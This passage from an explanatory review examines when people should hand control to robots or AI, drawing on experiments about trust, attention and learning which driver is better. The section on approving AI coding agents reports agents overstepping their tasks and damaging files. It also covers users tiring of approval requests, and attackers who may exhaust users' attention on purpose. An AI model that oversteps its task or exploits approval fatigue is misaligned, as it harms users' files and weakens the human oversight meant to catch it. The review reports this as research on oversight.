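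Weak metaknowledge may not be the whole explanation. People without advice kept some photographs even at certainty 1, when they had good reason to try the AI. When the software delegated automatically, people reported higher certainty regardless of how difficult the photograph was. Fügener and colleagues suggest that some may have done this to stop the software from taking photographs away from them. Such a preference for control, like the control premium, could help explain why people delegated so few photographs.

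Showing people the correct answer did not help either. In a later experiment with 289 people, half saw their own answer, the AI's answer and the correct one after each photograph. They delegated 12.4% of photographs and got 54.4% right, while the others delegated 12.0% and got 53.4% right. These workers were far less accurate than the earlier ones, and half of them delegated at most one photograph in a hundred. Many may have paid little attention to the task, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether feedback helps people who are trying.

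The classifier dates from the mid-2010s, and the study does not seem to have been replicated with a current model. If the AI had been right 99% of the time, anyone who delegated everything would have scored 99%, so metaknowledge would hardly have mattered and the main remaining mistake would have been delegating too little. Metaknowledge would still matter on harder work, where a newer model fails on some cases that a person can handle.

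The AI's success as a delegator may not carry over to newer systems either. Inception v3's average confidence was 76.9%, almost exactly its true accuracy. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) tested language models in a game where they could answer a question or pass it to a teammate. The models could judge their own abilities only to a limited extent, and their choices sometimes contradicted the reasoning they had just given.

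### Trusting the machine too much

The online workers mostly kept too many photographs, but misjudgement can also lead people to leave a failing machine in control. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes pilots who trusted their autopilot and did not take over even as it crashed their Airbus, and the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who did not intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for about a day before running aground.

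The last row of the table of beliefs is a mild case of the same error. The operator believes the robot is as good as they are, but it succeeds on only 85% of steps. Leaving it alone loses them 21 points, more than three times what the overconfident operator loses by taking over. The loss is larger because this operator's belief is wrong by 10 percentage points, compared with 4 for the overconfident operator, and machines that break down can fall short of expectations by much more. In Lee's pasteurisation plant, operators checked automation more often when they did not trust it, so an operator who trusts a machine too much may be watching it least when it begins to fail.

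One person can make both kinds of error. Participants in the photograph experiments made both whenever they kept one photograph that they got wrong and the AI would have got right, and delegated another that the AI got wrong and they would have got right. Telling such a person to trust the AI more would correct some mistakes and add others. A crew that does not know its instruments have failed has a different problem, which a better understanding of its own skill would not solve.

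### Separating confidence from preference

Bao, Edelson and Hare (2026), in *Deciding for others alters metacognition leading to responsibility aversion*, separate overconfidence from a preference for control with a model of when people delegate:

Δ = *Q*d − *Q*l + *ϕ*d

Here *Q*d is the person's estimate of the delegate's chance of being right, and *Q*l is their estimate of their own chance. *ϕ*d is their preference for delegating, which is negative if they would rather decide themselves. The person tends to delegate if Δ is above zero and to decide alone if it is below.

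Suppose someone is 80% sure of their answer and could pass the decision to experts who are right 90% of the time. If they have no preference about who decides, Δ is 0.10 and they delegate. If they prefer to decide for themselves, with a preference of −0.15, Δ falls to −0.05 and they keep the decision. Someone with no preference who wrongly feels 95% sure also has a Δ of −0.05 and makes the same choice.

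To tell such people apart, Bao and colleagues measured confidence in a simple visual task. Participants saw two circles for 0.7 seconds, one with 50 dots and the other with 52 to 74, and said which had more. In one part, they had to answer and then rate their confidence, with payments that rewarded honest ratings. In another part, 117 of them could pass the decision to a panel of experts with an accuracy of 70% or 90%. As the model predicts, they delegated more often when the difference in dots was small and when the experts were more accurate.

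Most participants leaned towards deciding for themselves, which made them less accurate and cost them money. Without feedback, participants were underconfident on average, so overconfidence doesn't explain this preference. Participants with stronger preferences in either direction tended to have lower final accuracy, although the correlations were modest, between −0.22 and −0.26.

The photograph studies pointed mainly to misjudged ability, whereas the dot experiment found a preference for deciding. The tasks may account for some of this difference. Anyone can see that 50 dots are hard to tell from 52, and participants' confidence rose steadily as the task got easier. A person who mixes up two dog breeds may not realize there is anything to be unsure about. The delegates also differed, since Bao and colleagues offered a panel of experts rather than an AI.

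In the dot experiment, as in the one on coloured shapes, errors in measuring confidence could be mistaken for a preference for control. Participants rated their confidence and decided whether to delegate in separate parts of the experiment, so someone who felt 90% sure but modestly reported 80% would seem to want control more than they did.

The same experiment provides some evidence about responsibility, which the studies of the control premium mostly left out. On half the trials, the result determined the pay of all four members of the participant's group. Participants were just as accurate on these trials but slightly less confident, and they delegated more often to the 90% experts, though not to the 70% experts. In simulations, the drop in confidence was enough to produce the extra delegation without any change in preference. Quadrupling the stakes for a participant playing alone did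 not lower confidence, so the size of the payoff probably did not cause the drop.

Performance feedback corrected participants' underconfidence when they decided only for themselves, but they remained less confident when deciding for the group. An operator responsible for passengers may likewise underestimate their own skill and be more willing to leave a machine in charge. That would make misuse more likely in an operator with no preference for control, but it might partly offset the error of one who keeps control too often.

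### Misjudged gains from AI tools

Users of modern AI tools have to decide what to delegate, how to ask for it and how carefully to check the result. They also have to judge whether the tool is saving them time. According to *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026), tools that work on their own for longer give users fewer chances to intervene, so their first instructions and later checks matter more.

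Experienced programmers got this last judgement badly wrong in early 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They could use AI tools, mainly the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, only on randomly selected tasks.

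Before the study, the developers predicted that AI would cut the time per task by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The size of the slowdown is uncertain, but even the low end of the interval is far from a 20% saving.

The developers therefore made an appraisal error, and months of working on the tasks barely changed their estimate. Using AI could still have been worth some extra time if it made the work less tiring. But a developer who used it only to finish sooner was choosing the slower option on average.

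METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why its results are hard to interpret. Ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time when AI was allowed (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

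Both figures probably understate the benefit, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One participant completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour may also have discouraged people from taking part. METR concludes that developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data are very weak evidence of how much more.

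Later measurements avoid some of these problems but do not compare people's estimates with an experiment on the same people. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used a language model to estimate how long the work of seven staff members would have taken without AI. The estimated savings ranged from 1.5 to 13 times, which METR treats as a soft upper bound on the true gain. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published in November, people spent up to eight hours trying to make a program run faster, using one of two Claude models assigned at random. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight hours with Opus 4.6. This speed-up of 1.8 times is relative to using an older AI rather than working without AI.

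METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When asked how much more valuable their work had become, respondents gave median answers of 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. The two measures can differ because people also use AI for jobs that would not have been worth doing without it. METR's own employees reported smaller gains in value than any other group. They may have lowered their answers, perhaps too far, because they knew about the 2025 trial, or AI may be less useful for their work.

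When the survey came out, METR knew of no study other than the 2025 trial that had collected both estimates and experimental measurements of the same quantity from the same people, so nobody can say whether developers still overestimate how much AI helps them. Participants in that first trial believed afterward that AI had saved them about 20% of their time, when it had slowed them down. In the second trial, returning participants saved a measured 18%. If that figure is roughly right, a belief that was off by about 40 percentage points in early 2025 had become nearly correct within a year because the tools had improved.

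## Too little attention to choose well

An operator who knows both success rates and has no preference about who is in control can still choose badly because they are busy. Deciding who should drive takes attention, as do driving, the radio and any other robots. Researchers call the mental capacity an operator has free at a given moment "cognitive availability".

### What the choice demands

Suppose scanner noise cuts the robot's success rate to 60% with 30 steps left. Taking over immediately would gain 3.3 points per step, or 96 points in total after subtracting the points lost by switching. To get them, the operator has to notice that there is a choice, assess the robot's state, predict how the remaining steps would go under each driver, and switch while enough steps remain.

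The robot does not stop when its scanner degrades, so an operator who is busy with the card task may not think of taking over. Running this way for ten steps loses 33 points. Supervising more robots lengthens the gaps between checks on each one. If an operator looks at four robots in turn for five steps each, a robot whose scanner degrades just after they look away will run unattended for 15 steps and lose 49.5 points. Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011), in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation*, warn that such delays can be catastrophic and argue that these systems need software to direct the operator's attention.

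A glance may not be enough to assess the robot. An operator who watches only one step will usually see nothing wrong, even if the robot succeeds on just 60% of steps. Over five steps, a robot at 60% has an 8% chance of making no mistakes, compared with 59% for a robot at 90%. An operator could therefore learn a good deal by watching five steps, but would be doing nothing else in the meantime.

Automation can free operators' attention for the main task but make them less aware of the machines. *Effects of automation on situation awareness in controlling robot teams* (2011) reviews experiments in which software took over planning the robots' paths. Operators became better at finding and locating targets, but the timing of their responses suggested that they were slightly less aware of where the robots were.

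To predict both outcomes, operators need to know how well they would drive now. If the card task has lowered their own success rate from 95% to 80%, they should still take over from a robot at 60%, but not from one at 90%. An operator who remembers driving well with nothing else to do could easily make the mistake of taking over from both. In Patton's warehouse simulation, harder work did not lower people's confidence in themselves.

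Switching control in time is hard for someone in the middle of another action. An operator who is talking on the radio may finish the message before reaching for the joypad, and loses another 3.3 points for each step of delay. In the helicopter simulation that Kirlik analysed, engaging the autopilot could take twice as long as the typing it was meant to cover.

### Directing robots while doing something else

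*Collaborative robots can augment human cognition in regret-sensitive tasks* (Schlafly, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2024) measured how directing robots affects a person's other decisions. Twenty-five people with at least 1,000 hours of video-game experience moved through a virtual city, collecting treasure and avoiding adversaries. Three simulated drones searched the city, and a small map showed the people they detected. Each participant played ten five-minute rounds, covering five conditions in two versions of the city. One condition had no drones, and the other four differed in how much instruction the participant had to give the drones.

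| How participants directed the drones | Actions needed to redirect all three | Game score compared with no drones |
|---|---|---|
| Drew a path for each drone | 12 | No detectable difference |
| Shaded the areas to search | 3 | No detectable difference |
| Shaded areas, which the drones combined with their own priorities | 3, but needed less often | Higher |
| Gave no instructions | 0 | No detectable difference |

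An electrocardiogram recorded the time between heartbeats. The heart beats faster under mental load, so the researchers took longer intervals as a sign of greater cognitive availability. To score decisions by regret, software calculated the best turn at each intersection, looking six intersections ahead and using only information the participant had.

Cognitive availability increased with the drones' autonomy, and was lowest when participants had to draw a path for each drone. Regret fell as autonomy increased, which means people navigated better. But better navigation did not always raise the score. Fully autonomous drones left participants free to think about their route, but had no information about where participants meant to go next. Only the shared arrangement produced a significantly higher score than playing without drones. That comparison was one of four and had a p-value of 0.031,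 so it would not be significant after a strict correction for multiple tests.

Schlafly and colleagues scored participants' decisions about which way to turn in the city. The experimenters set the drones' autonomy for each round, so participants never decided when to take or give up control of a drone. The study shows that managing robots can worsen a person's other decisions. Decisions about control seem likely to suffer in the same way, but the experiment did not test this.

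It is also unclear whether mental load caused the worse decisions. Heart rate also rises with physical effort and excitement, and the researchers attribute much of its trend to how much tapping and drawing each condition required. Cognitive availability and regret both changed with the drones' autonomy, but this does not prove that one caused the other. A lighter load would not always help, either. Schlafly and colleagues note that extra work can improve performance when a task demands little, which may apply to an operator who has watched a reliable robot for an hour.

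### Choosing a control mode with a poor view

In *Influence of situation awareness on control allocation for remote robots* (2013), Desai, Medvedev and colleagues ran two sets of experiments in which operators had to choose between control modes. They examined how the choice depended on the robot's reliability and on the operator's situation awareness, meaning their grasp of what is happening around the robot. Operators with poor situation awareness used the robot's autonomy more. They also performed worse, even when the autonomy was working reliably.

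Using more autonomy may have been the right response. An operator who cannot see the robot's surroundings well will drive it badly, while the robot's own sensors may work as well as before. If so, the expected-value rule favours the machine more, because only the human's success rate has fallen. The drop in performance does not show that operators chose the wrong mode, because a poor view would have made manual driving worse. Separating poor choices from the effect of a poor view would require comparing each operator's choices with the best allocation available to someone with the same view.

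Some evidence also points to misjudgement. According to the project report for this research, on the grants database Grantome, people trusted the robot more when their situation awareness was lower. Lower awareness does not make a robot more reliable, so the extra trust could keep an operator from taking over when the robot fails. Telling operators about the robot's status also raised their trust, but it increased their workload.

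### Manual driving and strategic choices

An operator with two robots has to decide whether to divide their attention between them or concentrate on one. Psychologists have studied this kind of choice with beanbags. In experiments that James, Hunt and Clarke (2022), in *Six of one, half dozen of the other*, describe and build on, participants threw a beanbag at one of two hoops, but had to choose where to stand before learning which hoop was the target. Each hoop was equally likely, so the chance of success from any position was

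½ × (success rate for hoop A from there) + ½ × (success rate for hoop B from there)

If a person can hit either hoop 80% of the time from the midpoint, they should stand there, because standing beside one hoop guarantees a success rate of little more than 50%. If the hoops are so far apart that they would hit only 20% of the time from the midpoint, they should stand beside one of them. Most people did not follow this rule, and where they stood had little to do with the distance between the hoops.

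Participants both chose the position and made the throw, so they may have concentrated on the throw and neglected the choice. Claydon, James and colleagues tested this idea with a computer game in *The role of framing, agency and uncertainty in a focus-divide dilemma* (2023). Participants parked a fire truck somewhere between two houses, one of which then caught fire. The truck drove itself to the fire for some participants, while others had to drive it.

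The researchers measured how much further from the centre people parked when the houses were far apart than when they were close together, with 0 meaning no adjustment and 1 meaning perfect adjustment. Average adjustments were about 0.4, much better than in the beanbag task. Driving the truck made no clear difference. Adjustment was 0.02 lower among 30 people who drove with the arrow keys than among 30 whose truck drove itself (95% interval from 0.16 lower to 0.10 higher). In an online experiment with 126 people, it was 0.04 lower among those who steered the truck around a corner with on-screen buttons (0.19 lower to 0.10 higher).

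These intervals are wide. A reduction of 0.19 would be almost half of the average adjustment, so the experiments rule out a very large effect of manual control but not a moderate one. Participants also parked the truck before they started driving, and had no time limit for parking it. No condition in the game reproduced the harder position of an operator who has to decide about control while steering.

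Unpredictability had a clearer effect. In the online experiment, adjustment was 0.15 lower when the truck's speed varied from trial to trial than when it was constant. In the two earlier experiments, the difference was 0.18 among people who had not yet played the other version. At the distances compared, the best place to park was the same in both versions, so people chose worse only because they could not be sure how far the truck would get. If this carries over to control decisions, an operator may allocate control less well with an erratic robot than with a steady one with the same average success rate.

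### When a habit is the best policy

It is sometimes reasonable not to weigh the options. According to the economist Herbert Simon's theory of bounded rationality, people make the best decisions that their limited memory and attention allow. If assessing the options takes effort, someone who always does the same thing may do better overall than someone who thinks each time. Thinking is worthwhile only if the expected gain over the best habit outweighs the effort.

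In the earlier example of five-step errands, taking over gains 13.5 points on a noisy errand and loses 1.5 on a clear one. Suppose the operator can tell which kind an errand is by studying the scanner display, but this takes attention worth 1 point. The table gives the average result per errand, relative to always leaving the robot in control.

| Share of errands with noise | Always leave the robot in control | Always take over | Check, then decide | Best policy |
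|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | −1.2 | −0.73 | Always leave |
| 10% | 0 | 0 | 0.35 | Check |
| 50% | 0 | 6 | 5.75 | Always take over |

Checking is worthwhile only when the operator is unsure what they will find. Even if checking took no points off the score, it would gain at most 1.35 points over the better habit, when 10% of errands are noisy. An operator who is also handling a radio call and would lose 1.5 points by checking should therefore never check. No other policy would score better on average, though an observer who saw this operator ignore the display and let the robot fail on a noisy errand might call it careless.

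In *Modeling strategic behavior in human-automation interaction* (1993), Kirlik makes a similar argument about the helicopter autopilot. An aid removes some demands on the operator but creates others, since somebody has to program it, engage it and disengage it. If these burdens outweigh the benefits, the aid should go unused. For example, a computer multiplies 28 by 34 far faster than a person can, but someone who first had to write a program to do it would be better off working it out by hand. Kirlik also cites an earlier flight simulation in which people were reluctant to use an autopilot because it was not worth the time and effort of setting it up.

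Kirlik used the model to find out what a well-adapted crew would do, and suggested that skilled people come close to this through long practice, without needing to calculate anything. The crews may therefore have settled on flying by hand, or on leaving the autopilot on, without comparing the two.

An aid can still be badly designed even when crews are right not to use it. These crews could not shorten the time the autopilot took to engage, but a designer could have made the controls faster.

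### Sensible and costly shortcuts

Almost any bad decision can look reasonable if one assumes that thinking took enough effort, so that assumption needs independent evidence. A sensible habit should change when the stakes rise or checking becomes easier. If people keep to it even when they have the information they need and the better rule is easy to apply, the habit probably does more harm than the saved effort justifies.

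By this test, the beanbag throwers had a habit that hurt their performance. They could predict their own success rates fairly accurately, and people who know the rule follow it easily. More motivation did not improve choices in a related experiment on where to look, *Inefficient Eye Movements* (James, Reuther and colleagues, 2019). Turning the task into a game raised success rates because participants made fewer errors in their responses, but they did not choose better places to look. They evidently had effort to spare and put it into carrying out the task.

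At a midpoint success rate of 20%, standing beside a hoop adds about 30 successes per 100 throws, and a person has to discover the rule only once. A few minutes of thought would therefore soon be worth the effort for someone who cared about the score, even if discovering the rule is the hard part and nobody knows in advance whether an hour of thought will produce one.

The evidence on the helicopter crews is less complete. The model predicts that some crews would start switching to the autopilot for typing if it took only a second to engage, whereas crews with a fixed habit would carry on as before. Kirlik changed the engagement time only in the model, so the study doesn't show whether these crews were following a fixed habit.

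### Approving an AI agent's actions

AI agents that write code often ask permission before running a command or changing a file. Each time, the user must decide whether to let the agent proceed or stop it and step in. A single session can produce hundreds of requests, and developers of agents worry about approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and Perplexity have called this a core vulnerability. It also cites work in which Google DeepMind expects attackers to wear users down with requests on purpose.

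Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve nearly all of its requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported an approval rate of 93%, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97%. These figures do not by themselves show that people have stopped reading the requests, because a careful user would also approve 97% of them if 97% were harmless.

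To find out what users would miss, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

This is the most direct evidence that people check requests less carefully as they review more of them, but it comes from a company explaining why it was replacing manual approval with its own software. Anthropic does not say whether it placed the dangerous command at random. If it did not, the testers who had got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, where a destructive command could not harm their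 own projects. That gave them less reason to read carefully, so developers may well do better on their own code.

People caught a larger share of bad requests in an experiment where such requests were common. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports that 34 participants who reviewed actions as the agent worked approved 96 of the 238 that overstepped its task, or 40%. They refused the other 60%, while Anthropic's testers refused about one dangerous command in seven. Each participant saw seven actions that overstepped the task, whereas each tester saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones. People may look harder after recently finding something wrong, although the two studies also used different tasks and different kinds of bad action.

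People may review less closely as requests accumulate, but *From Delegation to Action Approval*, an exploratory study of developers published in November 2026, still lists this as a hypothesis for others to test. The study also raises the question of whether demanding supervision leads developers to approve code they do not fully understand, or whether approving such code makes supervision demanding.

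Approving requests without reading them could be sensible when little is at stake. If one request in 1,000 would do damage and reading each one properly takes ten seconds, a developer would read for nearly three hours for every bad command they find. That is far too long to save a scratch file, but worthwhile to save a company's database. A sensible user would therefore read selectively, and there is some sign that users do. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. But they may reject some plans because they prefer another approach, not because they spot danger. The testers' failure to stop clearly dangerous commands suggests that many people do not look closely enough even to know which requests deserve a careful reading.

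Requests can be uninformative, which gives users less reason to read them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 31 cases, the request showed a command without making clear what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. Reading such a request carefully takes time and reveals almost nothing.

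Many users stop making the decision. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have at some point bypassed permission requests or told the agent not to ask again before running shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests turned off. Deciding in advance can save attention, but people may not decide well. In the first randomised sample of the study on agent overreach, participants who wrote permission rules beforehand blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who reviewed actions one by one.

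Some experienced users seem to spend less attention on approving individual actions. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's finding that new users let the agent run without approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5%. Anthropic takes this to mean that they watch the agent and step in when something goes wrong. Working this way takes fewer decisions than approving every action, and stepping in can stop a long task from going further off course. But it comes too late when a single command deletes files. In 80 of the 290 damage reports, the user had let the agent act without asking.

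## Learning from experience when to switch

An operator who gives the choice their full attention still has to learn both success rates by watching, and chance limits how fast anyone can do that. Suppose the operator succeeds on 95% of steps and the robot on 90%, and the operator keeps a tally to find out which of them is better. The standard formula for comparing two success rates gives the number of steps, *N*, to record under each driver:

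*N* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*h*(1 − *h*) + *m*(1 − *m*)] / (*h* − *m*)²

Using 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference where there is none to 5%, and using 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. With *h* = 0.95 and *m* = 0.90, the first factor is 7.84, the square bracket is 0.0475 + 0.09 = 0.1375, and the squared difference is 0.0025. The result is about 430 steps, or more than 14 trips of 30 steps, under each driver.

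| Success rates compared | Steps needed under each driver | Points lost per step by relying on the worse driver |
|---|---|---|
| 95% and 90% | 431 | 0.5 |
| 90% and 80% | 196 | 1 |
| 95% and 80% | 72 | 1.5 |
| 95% and 60% | 18 | 3.5 |

The last column leaves out effort and switching. Mistakes matter least for the differences that take longest to detect, so slow learning does less harm than the first row suggests. An operator can also act on weaker evidence than a scientist would require. An operator who chose whichever driver had done better so far would pick the right one about 76% of the time after 30 steps under each, and about 91% after 100.

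These are best cases because they assume the operator remembers every result and the rates stay the same. In Chiou and colleagues' arena, scanner noise and the card task could change the rates mid-trip, which made earlier results a poor guide to the next step.

### Seeing only one driver's results

Operators learning when to switch need to compare their own driving with the robot's, but they see only the results of whichever is in control. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, showed that this missing information can create a bias even when people reason correctly. People who repeat what has worked and drop what has failed become biased against options that at first look worse than they are, which Denrell and March call the hot stove effect.

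Experience corrects operators' overestimates of a robot, but not underestimates that make them stop using it. Suppose many operators each watch five steps by a robot that succeeds 90% of the time. About 8% of them will see it fail at least twice. If they conclude that it succeeds 60% of the time or less, take over and never try it again, nothing will correct their belief. Another 59% will see no failures and may think the robot is perfect, but they will leave it in control, and later failures will lower their estimate.

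The first group would seem to an observer to dislike machines, but they are only acting on what they saw. The same process can also lead to misuse, because an operator who crashes early under manual control and then hands over to the system for good will never discover that they had been unlucky.

Learning more slowly gives operators some protection against rejecting a good robot after a few early failures. If they waited for 20 steps instead of five before judging it, fewer than one in 2,000 would see a robot with a 90% success rate succeed on 60% of steps or less. But when scanner noise has cut the robot's success rate to 60%, waiting the 15 extra steps loses 49.5 points. Denrell and March make the general point that slower or less precise learning makes people less likely to reject good options but more likely to persist with bad ones.

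Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the argument to people who use a doubtful option less often instead of giving it up. An operator who lets a mistrusted robot drive only down short corridors still gets some evidence about it, but less than an operator who trusts it. The mistrustful operator therefore corrects a mistaken judgment of it more slowly.

In Fügener and colleagues' photograph experiments, people delegated barely more often when they also saw the AI's answers and the correct ones, so one-sided feedback cannot be the only obstacle to learning.

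### From beliefs to a switch

In *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, Gao and Lee (2006) turned these ideas into a model of when an operator switches between manual and automatic control. Decision field theory describes a decision as a preference that builds up over time until it is strong enough to act on. Gao and Lee added a feedback loop in which each decision affects what the operator sees next.

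The model starts with the operator's beliefs about the ability of the automation and about their own. When the operator can see how well one of them is doing, the belief moves part of the way towards the true ability:

new belief = old belief + (true ability − old belief) / *b*₁

If *b*₁ is 1, the display shows the ability perfectly and the belief is right at the next update. A larger value means a less informative display and slower learning. When the operator cannot see the ability, the belief drifts back towards its initial value:

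new belief = old belief + (initial belief − old belief) / *b*₀

Beliefs then feed trust in the automation and self-confidence, which also change gradually:

new trust = (1 − *s*) × old trust + *s* × belief about the automation + random variation

Self-confidence follows the same equation, using the operator's belief about their own manual ability. Preference for the automation is trust minus self-confidence. The operator hands control to the automation when this difference rises above a threshold *θ*, and takes over when it falls below −*θ*. Between the two thresholds, control does not change.

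Morita, Miwa and colleagues (2020), in *Cognitive Modeling of Automation Adaptation in a Time Critical Task*, describe the difference in reverse, as self-confidence minus trust. This must be a slip, because operators would then hand control to the automation when they trusted it least.

To see how the model produces inertia, suppose the robot is in control and scanner noise cuts its success rate from 90% to 60%, while the operator's self-confidence stays at 0.95. The table uses values from Gao and Lee's simulations (*b*₁ = 2, *s* = 0.5 and *θ* = 0.27) and leaves out the random variation.

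| Updates since the noise began | Belief about the robot | Trust | Trust minus self-confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.900 | −0.050 |
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.825 | −0.125 |
| 2 | 0.675 | 0.750 | −0.200 |
| 3 | 0.638 | 0.694 | −0.256 |
| 4 | 0.619 | 0.656 | −0.294 |

The operator takes over at the fourth update, when the difference passes −0.27. With the less informative display that Gao and Lee represent by *b*₁ = 10, the takeover would take 14 updates.

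Handing control back to the robot can take much longer. Suppose the scanner recovers just as the card task cuts the operator's own rate to 60%, and the operator knows their rate has dropped. They should hand over, because steering by hand loses 3.2 points per step, but they will do so only once their trust exceeds 0.87. This takes five updates if they can see how well the robot would be doing while they steer. But if they can judge the robot only when it is driving, their belief moves slowly back towards its initial value, and with *b*₀ = 50 the handover takes about 110 updates.

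Gao and Lee found the same contrast in their own simulation, where operators returned to repaired automation sooner if they could observe it while it was switched off. They suggest this difference may explain why earlier experiments disagreed. In one, trust did not fully recover after a pump's automatic control improved, while in others people went back to repaired automation without delay.

Some differences never lead to a switch. If the card task had cut the operator's rate only to 80%, the difference would settle at 0.10, well short of the threshold. Unless random variation pushed it over the threshold, the operator would keep steering and losing 1.2 points per step. Unlike the hot stove effect, this inertia affects even people who know both rates exactly.

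### How well the model fits

Gao and Lee compared the model with data from 24 people who ran a simulated orange-juice plant in four-minute trials over three days. On some trials, faults affected either the automatic or the manual controls and grew larger as the trials went on. Some operators heard sounds that reflected the state of the plant, and others heard meaningless noise. The model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variation in how much people used the automation in the four conditions. It also reproduced the operators' tendency to spend either all of a trial or none of it in automatic control.

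Gao and Lee chose the model's settings partly by searching for values that matched these data, so a good fit is not surprising. Changing one part of the model and observing the effect is more informative. They did this in one condition, with the following results.

| Change to the model | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| None | 79% |
| Visible abilities update beliefs fully at once | 80% |
| Trust and self-confidence follow beliefs at once | 77% |
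| No threshold | 6% |
| A threshold of 0.7 instead of 0.27 | 4% |

Removing either source of gradual learning from the model barely changes the fit, whereas removing the threshold ruins it because the simulated operators then switch back and forth within each trial. People's trust ratings did change gradually, but their behavior in this condition is better evidence of reluctance to switch than of slow learning.

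A threshold can be sensible when switching carries a penalty. With 30 steps left in the worked example, the expected-value rule favours a takeover if the operator's success rate is more than 3 percentage points above the robot's, so a threshold of 27 points would be far too high. This comparison is loose because Gao and Lee measured ability by the size of faults in a juice plant, not by success rates. They did not work out the best threshold for their operators.

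### Forty seconds to find the better driver

Small gaps between the drivers take hundreds of observations to detect, but in some tasks those come quickly. Morita and colleagues modelled an experiment by Maehigashi and colleagues in which 63 people kept a red circle on a winding line as it scrolled down a screen. They could steer with the arrow keys or press the space bar to let a program steer. Some steering commands failed, which made the circle lag. The share of commands that worked was set at one of five levels from 30% to 70%, separately for manual and automatic steering. People had 40 seconds on each of the 25 combinations.

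The circle could take up to 48 commands per second. The formula above gives about 380 observations under each driver to tell a 50% success rate from a 60% one, so an observer who could count every command would need only about eight seconds with each. People cannot count that fast, but they could see the lag, and on average they responded sensibly. They used automatic steering more when it worked better and less when manual steering worked better, and they switched more often when both worked badly.

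Morita and colleagues simulated this behaviour with ACT-R, a general model of human thinking that assigns realistic times to seeing, deciding and pressing keys. It chooses among rules such as "keep steering by hand" according to how useful each has been. After each reward, it updates the value of a rule with this equation:

*U*(*n*) = *U*(*n* − 1) + *α* × [*R*(*n*) − *U*(*n* − 1)]

*U* is the rule's estimated value, *R* is the latest reward, and *α* is the learning rate, set at 0.2. In the simplest version, every rule starts with a value of 5 and receives a reward of 10 when the circle is on the line and 0 when it is off. One success raises the value from 5 to 6, and a failure right after that lowers it to 4.8.

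A learner of this kind never becomes certain. However long it watched a robot that succeeds on 90% of steps, its estimate would keep varying with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, which is twice the gap between the robot and the operator in the worked example. In return, it would notice quickly if the scanner failed, because ten steps later the results from before the failure would make up only about a tenth of the estimate.

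The simplest version of the model used the automation about equally often regardless of how good manual steering was, and it did not directly compare the two drivers. Morita and colleagues therefore made two changes. They added up rewards over time, because key presses take time and gave manual steering fewer chances to earn a reward. They also allowed a switch only when the other driver's value is at least as high as the current driver's. Each value changes only while that driver is in control, so the model, like a real operator, gets feedback only on the driver in use.

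| What the model had to reproduce | Variation explained, simplest version | Variation explained, both changes |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the line | 79% | 97% |
| Share of time on automatic | 46% | 95% |
| Number of switches | 43% | 80% |

Even the improved model switched more often than people did. Its gate opens as soon as the two values are equal, with no threshold like Gao and Lee's. Adding one would be an obvious way to reduce the excess switching, but Morita and colleagues instead suggest modelling emotions such as disappointment. They test neither idea in their paper.

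The figures are averages across the 25 combinations, so they do not show that any individual learned in this way. They also do not show how well people chose. When the same share of commands got through, the program steered better than people did, so a person who always picked the driver with fewer failed commands would sometimes have picked the worse one.

### When the result comes late

On the line-following screen, people saw the consequences of a bad choice almost at once. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied what people learn when one result depends on many earlier choices. Twenty-six people each played six rounds of a naval game in which they commanded an aircraft carrier and five aircraft. Once a minute, for up to seven minutes, they decided how many aircraft would defend their carrier and how many would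 attack the enemy's. One AI adviser made suggestions about defence and another about attack. Players could see a running score, but the final score could reflect as many as 14 decisions.

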